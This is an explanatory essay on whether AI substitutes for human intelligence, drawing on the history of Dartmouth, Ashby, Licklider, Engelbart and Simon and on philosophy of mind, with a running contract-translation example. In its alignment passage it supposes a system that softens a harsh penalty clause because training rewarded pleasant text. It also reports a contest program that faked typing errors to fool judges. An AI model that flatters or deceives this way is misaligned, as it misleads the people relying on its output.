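# Is artificial intelligence a substitute for human intelligence, and what follows for AI safety?

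## What "substitute for human intelligence" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people ordinarily use their minds for, such as writing, planning, translating or playing chess. According to one common account, people developed AI to make up for the limits of human thought, and the best way to understand it is as a substitute for human intelligence. Whether this is right matters for AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from AI systems, because people who think a machine has taken over a judgement will want different safeguards from people who think a person still makes it with a machine's help.

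Definitions of AI differ in how much they refer to people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI as machine-based systems "capable of performing tasks that typically require human intelligence", so it defines AI by comparison with people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines AI as "non-biological intelligence", and intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals". Under this definition, a machine could be highly intelligent without doing anything that people do. Calling AI a "substitute" adds the claim that people stop doing a task once a machine can do it, and neither definition settles whether they do.

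### A contract to translate

Suppose a furniture maker in Valencia receives a supply contract in English, a language she does not read, and needs to know what she would be signing. She could hire a legal translator or paste the contract into a chatbot. The chatbot uses a large language model, an AI model that has learnt from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, summarising and translating.

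The chatbot only produces a Spanish text for her. An AI agent uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. An agent could fetch the contract from her inbox, translate it, look up the legal terms on the web, draft an objection to the delivery clause and send it to the buyer.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Suppose a system can interpret a harsh penalty clause correctly but softens it because readers rewarded pleasant text during training. That system is misaligned with a client who wants the truth. If it garbles the clause because it lacks the legal vocabulary, the fault is a lack of capability. Human oversight means the arrangements people use to monitor, correct or stop an AI system. In the example, it could be a translator who reads the Spanish text before the client relies on it,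 or a setting that makes the agent wait for approval before it writes to the buyer.

### Three claims in one sentence

"AI is a substitute for human intelligence" can be a historical, descriptive or practical claim, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The historical claim is that AI arose to compensate for limits of human cognition. Documents such as the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, can support or undermine it. The descriptive claim is that AI does what human intelligence does, in its place. Checking this requires looking at what the systems do and what people stop doing. The practical claim is that people should judge and govern AI as a replacement. Someone who holds this view might demand that a translation system meet the standard of a qualified translator, or that the law protect the translators whose work the system takes.

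None of these claims entails another. "Computer" was once a job title for people who calculated by hand. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) describes the digital computer's relation to these workers, who included Dorothy Vaughan at NASA, as displacement, Guest's term for a harmful takeover of mental work. A record of what the machines' builders intended could not have established what happened to these workers.

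Whether AI should replace people wherever it can is also an open question. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), expects machines to become better substitutes for labour and sees this as a reason to avoid building them that way. He argues that workers whom a machine can replace lose economic and political bargaining power, and that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too strong an incentive to automate. He prefers augmentation, which uses machines to raise what people can do while they keep doing the work. As a design principle, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents AI "not as a substitute for human labor or intelligence" but as an enabler of people. An agency that replaces its translators with AI violates this principle but doesn't disprove it, and the principle is no evidence that agencies will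 keep their translators.

### Four senses of "substitute"

In the **result sense**, a machine substitutes for a person if it produces the same result by whatever means. For the furniture maker, that result would be a Spanish text with the same legal content as the English one. Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025), in *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, tested something close to this. They used five systems to translate a 537-word legal contract and a 116-word news text from English into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. The systems were Google Translate, two OpenAI language models, and two workflows in which one of those models translated, reviewed and edited in turn. Evaluators with over ten years of translation experience rated the outputs from 1 to 4 for adequacy (faithfulness to the source) and for fluency. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through intermediate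 steps before answering, ranked first in five of six comparisons, with adequacy scores of 3.92 in Spanish and 3.94 in Catalan.

These marks are high, but no human translations were rated in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether any of the machines equalled a professional. The systems also date from 2024. The study's more lasting lesson is that whether a machine has delivered the same result depends on who measures it and what the text is for. Automatic metrics, which compare a translation with a reference version, put Google Translate first or joint first in seven of twelve comparisons, while the human experts mostly preferred o1-preview. A translation good enough for deciding whether to call a lawyer may also be useless in court.

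**The process sense.** Here a machine substitutes for human intelligence only if it goes through the same mental process as a person. A legal translator reads a clause, works out what it obliges each party to do, and looks for a term in Spanish law with the same effect. A language model might arrive at the identical sentence by a quite different route. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* adopts, sort the aims of AI research with this difference in view:

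| | Measured against people | Measured against ideal rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Systems that think like humans | Systems that think rationally |
| Acting | Systems that act like humans | Systems that act rationally |

Only the top left cell requires a substitute in the process sense. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. The test belongs in the cell below, because the judge never sees how the machine reached its answers. Russell and Norvig place AI at the bottom right, where the human mind is no longer the standard. So "AI does not think as we do" is a good objection to the process sense but is irrelevant to the result sense. Process still matters to the client, because if a system produces good translations in an unfamiliar way, its record on ordinary clauses is a weaker guide to how it will handle an unusual one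 than the same record would be for a human translator.

In the **labour sense**, a machine substitutes for human intelligence when an employer or client uses it in place of paid human work, as when the furniture maker uses the chatbot instead of hiring the translator. Economists measure how readily this happens with the elasticity of substitution. The machine's work need not be as good as the translator's, because the furniture maker may well prefer a rough version that costs almost nothing to a good one at a professional rate. Nor is equal quality always enough, since a court that accepts only a sworn translator's version keeps the translator in work however well the machine performs. The machine also costs money to use. In Briva-Iglesias and Dogru's test, the two workflows used roughly five and fifteen times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, as a single pass through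 a model.

**The prosthesis sense.** A prosthesis makes up for something that a person lacks. *On cognitive artifacts* applies the word to objects, such as calculating and measuring devices, that couple so closely with the mind that they act "like a brain prosthesis". The translation system makes up for the furniture maker's lack of English in this way. This sense is closest to the origin claim, and it is easy to shift from it to the others without noticing.

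### Compensating is not the same as replacing

A hearing aid and an interpreter both help a person who would otherwise miss what someone said, but only the interpreter takes over the understanding. The hearing aid compensates for weak hearing, and its wearer still follows the conversation and decides what to answer. The interpreter follows the foreign speech in the client's place and gives the client a translation.

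The same distinction applies to the contract. If the furniture maker reads English with difficulty, a tool that explains each hard term compensates for her weakness, and she still does the reading. If she reads no English, a full machine translation both compensates and substitutes. If a translation agency replaces a translator whose English and Spanish are both excellent with a machine to save money, the machine substitutes without compensating, because the translator had no deficit.

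Writers on AI as an enhancement of people rely on the same gap. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, use the term "intellectual augmentation". They count a brain-computer interface as attention augmentation whether it stimulates the brain directly or merely alerts the wearer when her mind wanders. In both cases, she does the attending. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* says AI should compensate for human limits in memory, attention and data processing, and rejects the word "substitute" in the same passage. This position is consistent, so the two halves of the common account need separate proof. Even if historians established that every founder of AI meant to compensate for the limits of human thought, it would not follow that what they founded is, or ever was, a substitute for human intelligence.

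### The task, the job and the client's judgement

Whichever sense is meant, we also have to specify what the machine is a substitute for. According to *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), AI can either substitute for or complement a person's effort, which includes skills, bundles of skills and the job. Three levels matter in the translation example.

Substituting for human intelligence can mean taking over a single task, such as translating a contract into Spanish. Most evidence about machine translation concerns tasks like this. A machine can take over such a task once, for one client, without wider consequences.

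The translator also asks the client what the text is for, warns that an English legal concept has no Spanish counterpart, keeps the document secret and answers for her mistakes. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) lists confidentiality, jurisdiction-specific concepts and the still-developing rules on liability among the areas where AI brings risk to the profession. It also cites a large evaluation of the European Commission's own translation system, which found that the system's handling of legal terms varied widely with the language pair, the type of text and the kind of term. *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (2025), on the United States federal workforce, argues that within one line of work AI may complement part of what an employee knows, demand new skills for another part, and substitute for routine subtasks. AI can also reduce the number of jobs without doing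 anyone's whole job. If six translators who now revise machine drafts each get through twice as much text, the agency needs only three of them unless orders grow.

The last level is the client's ability to judge the result. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from translated law questions of the kind that developers use to test language models. In a Danish version, a 200-acre tract of land becomes 200 hectares partway through, about two and a half times the area. A Romanian version translates "the estates of the two decedents", which are legal entities that can sue a company, as the dead people's wealth, which can't sue anyone. An alert reader might notice a problem in either text but could not tell from the translation alone what the original said. Fluent wording makes the result even harder to judge. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface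 Fluency* (2026) warns of this in clauses that language models draft from scratch. For example, a polished privacy clause may fail to separate the duties of the firm that decides how to use personal data from those of the firm that only processes them.

The furniture maker could not have checked a human translator's work either. She would have relied on the translator's qualifications and reputation, and on being able to sue. Using a chatbot therefore doesn't take away any ability to judge translations, though it may leave her without those assurances. A bilingual lawyer does have that ability, and could lose it if she stops reading the English originals. *Doom Researching* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, which preserves or builds a person's own capacity, from substitution, which leaves it unused and at risk of declining. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) turns this distinction into a test, counting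 a use of AI as complementary if it increases the person's ability to do the task unaided.

The test is clear and strict. The furniture maker's use of the chatbot fails it because her unaided English is no better afterwards, even though she lost no skill. Guest's example of the pocket calculator shows that the effect depends heavily on the user. She argues that for a child who has not learnt to add, the calculator displaces a skill that should have formed, while an adult who can already add loses nothing. Even the adult's case is hard to label. Guest lists it in a table as replacement, which she regards as neutral, but calls it "likely enhancement" in her text, though she allows the types to overlap.

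This level matters most for human oversight, because a reviewer can approve a translation without being able to tell whether it is sound. The safety report's glossary includes a related failing, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny of its output.

### The rival descriptions

Four other descriptions could replace "substitute". AI may be an aid that makes work easier for the person who still does it. It may be an extension of human thought. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can count as part of its user's mind if she relies on it steadily enough, and the same may be true of AI. It may be a different kind of intelligence, with strengths and failures that differ from human ones. Or it may be an ordinary technology that spreads through firms and public bodies at the same pace as earlier inventions and stays under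 the control of the people who run those organizations.

These descriptions do not all deny the same thing. Someone who thinks AI is a different kind of intelligence rejects the process sense but can still expect machines to take over most contract translation. Someone who calls it an aid is often saying how engineers ought to build it. Calling AI an ordinary technology is compatible with the labour sense, since ordinary machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries.

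## What the founders of AI said they were trying to do

Several founders of AI wrote down their motives, which helps test the claim that people developed AI to make up for the limits of human thought. The best-known document is a 1955 grant application in which four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed research at IBM. Claude Shannon, of Bell Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information.

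### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

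None of the obstacles the founders listed was a weakness in human thinking that machines would make up for. Existing computers might be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the main difficulty was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines. This was a human inability, but it belonged to the few people trying to build AI, and it was delaying their work. They also complained that a machine that tries every possible answer in turn is inefficient. They planned to copy human thought. They guessed that much of it consists of manipulating words according to rules, and that a hunch owes something to randomness guided by intuition. Like Turing's imitation game of 1950, their plan used human performance as the standard for machines to reach.

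The proposal therefore gives little support to the idea that AI began as compensation, but some to the idea that it began as a substitute. If the project succeeded, problems "reserved for humans" would no longer be reserved for them. Rochester's short biography, attached to the proposal, states more directly that he had been working on how to get machines to do tasks that only people could do before. This is substitution for single tasks, in the result sense. The four did not propose to do without mathematicians, or explain why it would be good for machines to take over the tasks. The 2006 reprint in *AI Magazine* left out the pages on their individual research interests, so it is evidence of their common programme and not of each man's reasons.

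They also did not speak for everyone who came. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that most participants stayed only briefly, did no real joint work and carried on with their existing approaches. He had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" after editing a volume of papers, *Automata Studies*, with Shannon. Shannon had wanted a modest title for that volume. McCarthy found many of its papers pedestrian, and this time he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought one of the only two working programs to Dartmouth, kept calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years.

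### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a 1956 paper in *Automata Studies*, W. Ross Ashby gave the motive that is missing from the proposal. Ashby, an English psychiatrist who built self-regulating machines, wrote that people had built "a civilization beyond our understanding" and that it was getting out of hand. He thought looking for a genius to sort it out would not help, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He concluded that human intellectual power is as limited as muscular power.

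Ashby also drew a remedy from the comparison with muscles. The great gain in strength came when James Watt found a way to use the power in nature, rather than from breeding stronger slaves, which the Romans could have tried. A workman in Ashby's day could use about a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would turn an IQ of 100 into one of a million.

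Ashby argued that such a machine would amplify selection. Any random source will eventually produce the solution to a problem. A doodling child may write that cos²x + sin²x = 1, but will just as readily write that the sum is 2, whereas a mathematician writes fewer equations and selects the true ones. The correct equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, specifying the equation takes about 73 binary digits, since 50¹³ is roughly 2⁷³. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce those digits more than a hundred thousand times a second.

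According to a familiar objection, a machine can select only what its designer made it select, so it can't outdo him. Ashby replied that medieval engineers could have argued similarly that no machine would ever give out more work than a man puts in. Yet when a stoker lifts coal into a furnace, the burning coal then drives the wheels of a factory. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the second involves far more of it.

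Selection can work in the same way if a person's small choice triggers a larger selection. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green. Choosing between two options is a selection of one bit. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

To solve a social problem, people would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. They would then couple the economy to a machine that would keep making random changes until those conditions held. Ashby had built a small device on this principle, the homeostat, which tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until its four needles stayed centred.

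The search could take impossibly long. With a thousand quantities to set and a hundred possible values for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the machine could settle each quantity separately, it would need only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one a second. Ashby thought real economies often divide into partly independent pieces, which would shorten the search, but he claimed only that the method might work.

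Ashby's essay fits the origin claim better than anything in the Dartmouth proposal, but his amplifier does little to help a person think. The person chooses the goal, and the machine does the main selecting. In another of his examples, the directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager and then no longer choose the staff themselves. The machine compensates for a person's limits by substituting for the person, as it does for the furniture maker who reads no English. Ashby's measure also overstates the machine's achievement, because a count of bits depends on how many alternatives were ruled out and not on how hard they were to judge. Green's number, for example, is easy to find in an alphabetical directory of any length.

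### Licklider's working hours and Engelbart's brick

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, formed his view of human limits by keeping track of his own work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that in the spring and summer of 1957 he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that he had chosen problems largely by how much clerical work they involved. He acknowledged that his record of himself proves little about scientists in general. The limit he found was one of time and drudgery, since he had no trouble understanding the results once he had them.

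Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would search, calculate and plot. He supported this by comparing human and machine strengths, as the Fitts list had done in 1951. He did not want machines merely to extend the human arm or eye, or people to do only what engineers had failed to automate.

Someone still loses a task under this arrangement. Licklider had spent hours telling an assistant how to plot graphs, and a computer that plotted them on request would be a partner to him but a substitute for the assistant. He also expected the partnership to be temporary, as he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He estimated that the intervening period would last 15 years, but said the figure "may be 10 or 500".

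Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, began from a worry like Ashby's. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he argued that human problems were growing in complexity faster than population or output, and that solutions were becoming more urgent (Engelbart, 1962). In the shorter version that Howerton and Weeks (1963) published in *Vistas in Information Handling*, the first goal is again to find what limits a person's handling of information. Yet Engelbart thought a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", because tools, language, methods and training could still be improved so much.

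Engelbart and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick to show how much depends on tools. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and their arms tired. Engelbart suggested that if every pencil were that unwieldy, people with brains as good as ours would have kept different records and written down fewer long arguments. The experiment only measured handwriting, so his claim about a whole civilization is conjecture.

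Engelbart expected better tools to have the opposite effect. For example, he imagined a writing machine with a stylus that copied passages from old drafts into new ones, so that an author could quickly reorder ideas. This is augmentation in the strict sense, because the author still does the writing. Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to Ashby, because he did not want to make people themselves more intelligent. He later accepted it because he reasoned that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods.

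The origin claim fits this tradition, intelligence amplification, better than it fits the Dartmouth proposal. But of the three men, only Ashby thought the problem was the human intellect itself. Licklider blamed clerical work, and Engelbart blamed poor equipment and methods. Both wanted people to keep making the judgements, at least for the time being.

### Simon's theory of human limits and his program

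Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, produced a famous theory of human limits and one of the first AI programs. This does not by itself show that he built the program to overcome those limits.

Simon thought that people have limited information and limited power to compute, and that getting more of either takes time and effort. They therefore "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. A factory manager who needs steel, for example, takes a supplier with an acceptable price and delivery date rather than comparing every supplier in the world. Simon regarded satisficing as imperfect but still rational. Many economists of his time instead assumed a decision-maker who knows the options, ranks the outcomes consistently and calculates which choice is best, and Simon thought no such person existed. The historian of science Lorraine Daston, in *Simon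 and the Sirens* (2015), traces his idea, bounded rationality, to his *Administrative Behavior* (1947), though he coined the term ten years later.

The program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in symbolic logic and faced the same kind of limits, because no computer could try every possible sequence of steps. Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but don't guarantee success, and described them as similar to those people use. For example, the program worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known statement of the form "if A, then B" and then tried to prove A. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise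 on the foundations of mathematics, and found a better proof for one of them.

Simon had thus given a machine a human way of coping with too much to compute. He did this largely to study how people think. His memoir of his colleague, *Allen Newell* (National Academy of Sciences, 1997), describes Newell's aim from the autumn of 1955 as "understanding and modeling the human mind". Copying human short cuts would be an odd way to make up for the limits of human thinking. The choice of theorems also counts against that purpose, since Whitehead and Russell had published proofs of them decades earlier. Simon did expect machines to become substitutes. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a man can do. But he was forecasting where the research would lead, and the forecast doesn't depend on any human deficiency.

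People carried out the Logic Theorist's program by hand before it ran on a computer. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces Simon's account of the evening in January 1956 when they did this. He and Newell wrote the rules for each part of the program in English on index cards, and put the contents of its memory on more cards. They gave the cards to some graduate students, Simon's wife and his three children, who were nine, eleven and thirteen. Each person carried out one routine or supplied one piece of memory, and acted only when the routine at the next level up called for it. The group proved the theorems, but Simon thought its members were no more responsible for the proofs than the slave boy in Plato's *Meno* is for the geometry Socrates leads him through by asking questions.

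Daston thinks the scene shows how much the program owed to the factory. Factories divide a complex job into simple steps, and computer subroutines extended that principle, along with "the intellectual deskilling that went with it". She also argues that bounded rationality imposes limits as well as admitting them. She thinks the designers of such procedures did something closer to putting on a blindfold than to conceding bad eyesight. A nine-year-old could help to prove a theorem that evening because the procedure left no room for insight. The deskilling Daston describes is a feature of the procedure and doesn't imply that any logician lost a skill.

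Daston was commenting on several essays, including one by the historian Stephanie Dick on early theorem-proving programs. The logician Hao Wang wrote rival programs and boasted that they proved more theorems in less time than Simon's. Daston credits Dick with bringing out differences between forms of reasoning that look identical at first glance, by attending to how each side implemented its programs. Wang's boast makes sense if the aim is a substitute in the result sense, but it is irrelevant to Newell and Simon's aim of reproducing the way people reason.

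### Divided labour and wartime guns

People divided up mental work long before computers existed. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony organized the calculation of new mathematical tables for the French government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into numerical instructions, and a third group of sixty to eighty people, most of whom knew only addition and subtraction, did the sums. The English mathematician Charles Babbage described the scheme in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) and saw that a machine could do the third group's work. He was already trying to build one, the difference engine. Part of his motive was to avoid the many mistakes that human calculators and printers made in tables, which supports the origin claim. But a machine could take over the sums only because de Prony had already reduced them to steps that needed almost no skill.

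In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Matteo Pasquinelli extends this history to present-day AI. He argues that AI imitates the way people organize labour and social relations, not the biological brain. On this view, managers divide and measure a job before engineers automate it, and they do so to cut costs and gain control, even when workers do the job well.

Penn (2023), in *Animo nullius*, traces elements of AI's theory to "capitalism, not neurophysiology". Simon based his account of decision-making on the study of administration, and Frank Rosenblatt, who devised an early neural network called the perceptron, drew on the economics of Friedrich Hayek. Penn describes the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the Dartmouth group, as keen to enlist academics in promoting American dominance over the Soviet Union. It gave the group $7,500 of the $13,500 they had requested, though McCarthy remembered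 asking for $15,000. Robert Morison, the official who approved the grant, had doubts about the project and called it a "modest gamble".

Penn's evidence is more about where the founders got their models and money than about what they wanted machines to do. A theory that began in office management can still be a theory of the mind. Rosenblatt's link to economics is also weaker than Penn suggests, because the Hayek book that Rosenblatt cited, *The Sensory Order*, is a work of psychology. Even so, the history of divided labour explains why Newell and Simon could write reasoning out as small steps and hand them to children, which the origin claim leaves unexplained.

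Human limits matter much more in the history of anti-aircraft guns, where engineers built machines to do calculations because people were too slow. A bomber flying at 300 miles an hour travels more than a mile and a half in the twenty seconds a shell might take to reach it, so gunners had to aim well ahead of it and could not work out where by hand. The mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948) that faster aircraft had made it necessary to build the calculations into the aiming apparatus. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict a pilot's path statistically from his movements so far.

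Two of the Dartmouth four had done this kind of work before. Shannon had studied systems for aiming guns at Bell Laboratories, and Rochester had spent seven years developing radar. But Wiener's research led more directly to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and McCarthy later wrote that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with it. By 1960 computers could also be the slow part. Licklider imagined a commander who formulated a problem one day, spent the next with a programmer and received a twenty-foot sheet of numbers the following week, after the battle was over.

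### Gehlen's theory of technology

In *Der Mensch* (1940), the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen described human beings as deficient creatures who lack the fur, claws and reliable instincts that fit other animals to their surroundings, and who use technology to make up for what they lack. He later distinguished between tools that replace missing organs (a spear in place of claws), tools that strengthen the organs people have (a hammer for the fist) and tools that spare them effort (a cart for carrying loads). If Gehlen is right, AI compensates for human deficiency regardless of what McCarthy wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation, because the thesis is about what technology does for people, not what its inventors intend.

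The thesis is equally true of coats and ploughs, so it doesn't explain why four researchers wanted to simulate intelligence in 1955, or why researchers wrote early programs to do logic and play checkers, which some people already did very well. The explanation of the gun-aiming machines is much more specific. Aircraft became too fast for calculation by hand to keep up, which gave people more reason to build the machines. No similar change had made human reasoning inadequate just before Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist.

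Even if Gehlen's thesis were narrowed to mental deficiencies, it would still cover writing, the abacus and the logarithm table. Engelbart accepted this consequence. He counted language and pencils among the means of augmentation, and wrote that in a sense the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries. Gehlen's thesis doesn't make AI a substitute for human intelligence either, since a tool such as a hammer can make up for a deficiency while a person still does the work.

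### Intentions and present-day systems

The founders' papers are good evidence of what they intended, though they may be somewhat slanted because McCarthy and his colleagues were asking for money and Ashby was trying to win over sceptics. But we can't learn much from them about what AI systems are now. Newell and Simon wrote human rules of thumb into the Logic Theorist by hand, while a language model acquires its abilities by training on text. So the first program's imitation of human reasoning is no reason to think that a chatbot reasons as people do.

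People can also come to use a machine for something its designer didn't intend. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that would help an author rearrange her own sentences. Word processors let her do that, but on the same computer she can now ask a chatbot to write the whole draft. The chatbot that translates the furniture maker's contract would produce the same Spanish text whether its builders had hoped to help her, replace the translator or understand the mind.

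## Whether AI replaces, extends or differs from human intelligence

The philosophical case for calling AI a replacement starts from the idea that intelligence lies in what a thinker does, or in how its thinking is organized, whatever the thinker is made of. If so, a machine could have the same intelligence as a person and replace one. Turing's imitation game, the functionalist theory of mind, and Newell and Simon's claims for their programs all support this conclusion, but each needs different evidence.

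### The case for replacement

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought it absurd to decide whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words. He replaced the question with the imitation game, in which a judge has to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, takes Turing to mean that passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since people who can't type would fail. Turing accepted that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person, but he replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if some machine could play the game well.

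The argument depends on the assumptions that an open-ended typed conversation draws on everything that matters in intelligence, and that the judge is skilled enough to notice if a machine lacks any of it. If a machine passed but a better judge then identified it as a machine, or if it failed at simple reasoning outside the game, one of these assumptions would be wrong.

According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it leads to. Thirst, for example, is caused by a lack of water and makes a person look for a drink. Anything with a state that has these causes and effects is thirsty, even if it has no brain cells. Machine functionalism adds that the states of the mind are those of a computer, and that the same computation can run on cogs, relays or silicon chips. Poggio Lab introduces a current version by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. In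 *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever material carries it out, and he regards language models as real intelligence rather than an imitation of it.

Functionalism requires more of a machine than the imitation game does, because the machine's inner states must be related to one another as a person's are. A functionalist can therefore deny that a particular chatbot thinks, however good its answers are. Under functionalism, a substitute in the process sense is possible, but showing that anyone has built one requires evidence about how the system works.

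In 1957 Herbert Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use these words of machines without explaining them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon and Allen Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". Their claim became known as the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical system that processes symbols, such as a digital computer, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. They supported it by comparing programs with records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

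This claim is easier to test than functionalism in general. A program that solves the same problems as people but by different steps doesn't think in the sense Newell and Simon meant. Chess programs fail this test. In *Complementary Intelligence*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2026) notes that they examine many more positions than people, who follow only a few sequences of moves but judge the resulting positions much better.

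Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that Simon drew his theory of the mind from the computer. He learnt to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954 and soon began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He later wrote that, because computers do one thing at a time, it was natural to suppose that people do too. Simon largely accepted this history, but added that only researchers who already wondered how people process information would have used a computer in that way. A theory can be true wherever it came from, but if a theorist builds a feature of the computer into his account of people, finding that feature in both is poor evidence that they think alike.

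### Aircraft and birds

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI researchers should stop trying to build imitation people. They drew a comparison with the history of flight. For centuries, they wrote, inventors gave their flying machines flapping wings, feathers and even beaks, which made sense while nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers treated lift, stability, control and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems, and solved them with devices that no bird has. Aircraft now fly at three times the speed of sound, though Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch. Experimenters discovered the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, by working with artificial flyers, and only afterwards could anyone recognize it in a gull's wing.

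They also thought Turing's game was a bad experiment. If a judge finds no difference between person and machine, the machine may be very good or the judge may have asked poor questions. The game also gives no credit for partial success and rewards deception. In the Loebner competition, a contest based on the game, a winning program made typing mistakes on purpose and corrected them at human speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed, informative paragraphs.

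Hayes and Ford expected that researchers who gave up the game would turn from machines that replace people to machines that amplify them, as hydraulic power amplifies muscles. The analogy with flight is a good argument against copying people, but it doesn't show that researchers would stop building machines that replace them. Hayes and Ford praised engineers for reaching functional goals "by any means available", and a machine that does a person's job by any means available is a substitute in the result sense. The telegraph took over messages from carrier pigeons without having wings. Hayes and Ford also looked forward to "idiot savants" that would mow lawns and prepare tax returns, and a program that prepares a tax return does what an accountant would otherwise do.

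Another of Hayes and Ford's claims, that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless", has fared badly. Developers now train language models to continue text as its human writers did, which imitates what people write but not how they come to write it. The resulting systems translate contracts and write computer programs. Hayes and Ford could answer that developers then train the models further to be helpful, and that copying people's typing mistakes doesn't make a chatbot more useful. But imitation has been a much better route to useful machines than they expected.

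### Toasters and chocolate rabbits

Grace (2020) points out in *Automated intelligence is not AI* that machines often take over mental work without doing anything that looks like thinking. People probably once toasted bread by holding it near a fire, watching its colour and moving it. A toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat for a set time. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, but a mould's shape contains all that knowledge. A self-cleaning oven gets very hot, whereas a person cleaning an oven identifies different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them.

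Grace explains the pattern by the resources each method uses. Our ancestors used judgement to toast bread because they had plenty of intelligence and not much bread. They could have done it without judgement by leaving slices at many distances from the fire and eating the one that came out well, but that would have wasted the others. When the same problem keeps coming up, it becomes worth spending resources once on a tool that solves it, which frees the intelligence for something else.

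Grace's examples show that "substitute for human intelligence" is too broad to define AI, since it covers a rabbit-shaped tin, and that a machine can take over a mental task without being intelligent. A defender of the replacement view can reply with her own distinction between flexible intelligence and inflexible tools. A toaster replaces a single use of intelligence, which its designer chose in advance. A system that can translate a contract, explain a tax rule and plan a meal without needing a new tool for each task replaces some of the flexible intelligence that people use to handle whatever comes up.

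Changing a task shows whether a system can adapt or has only learnt that one task. Togelius describes systems that the AI company DeepMind trained to play Atari video games. Each game took the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn, while a person usually needs less than an hour. If someone then changed the colours or a few pixels, the trained system could no longer play, whereas a person could adapt.

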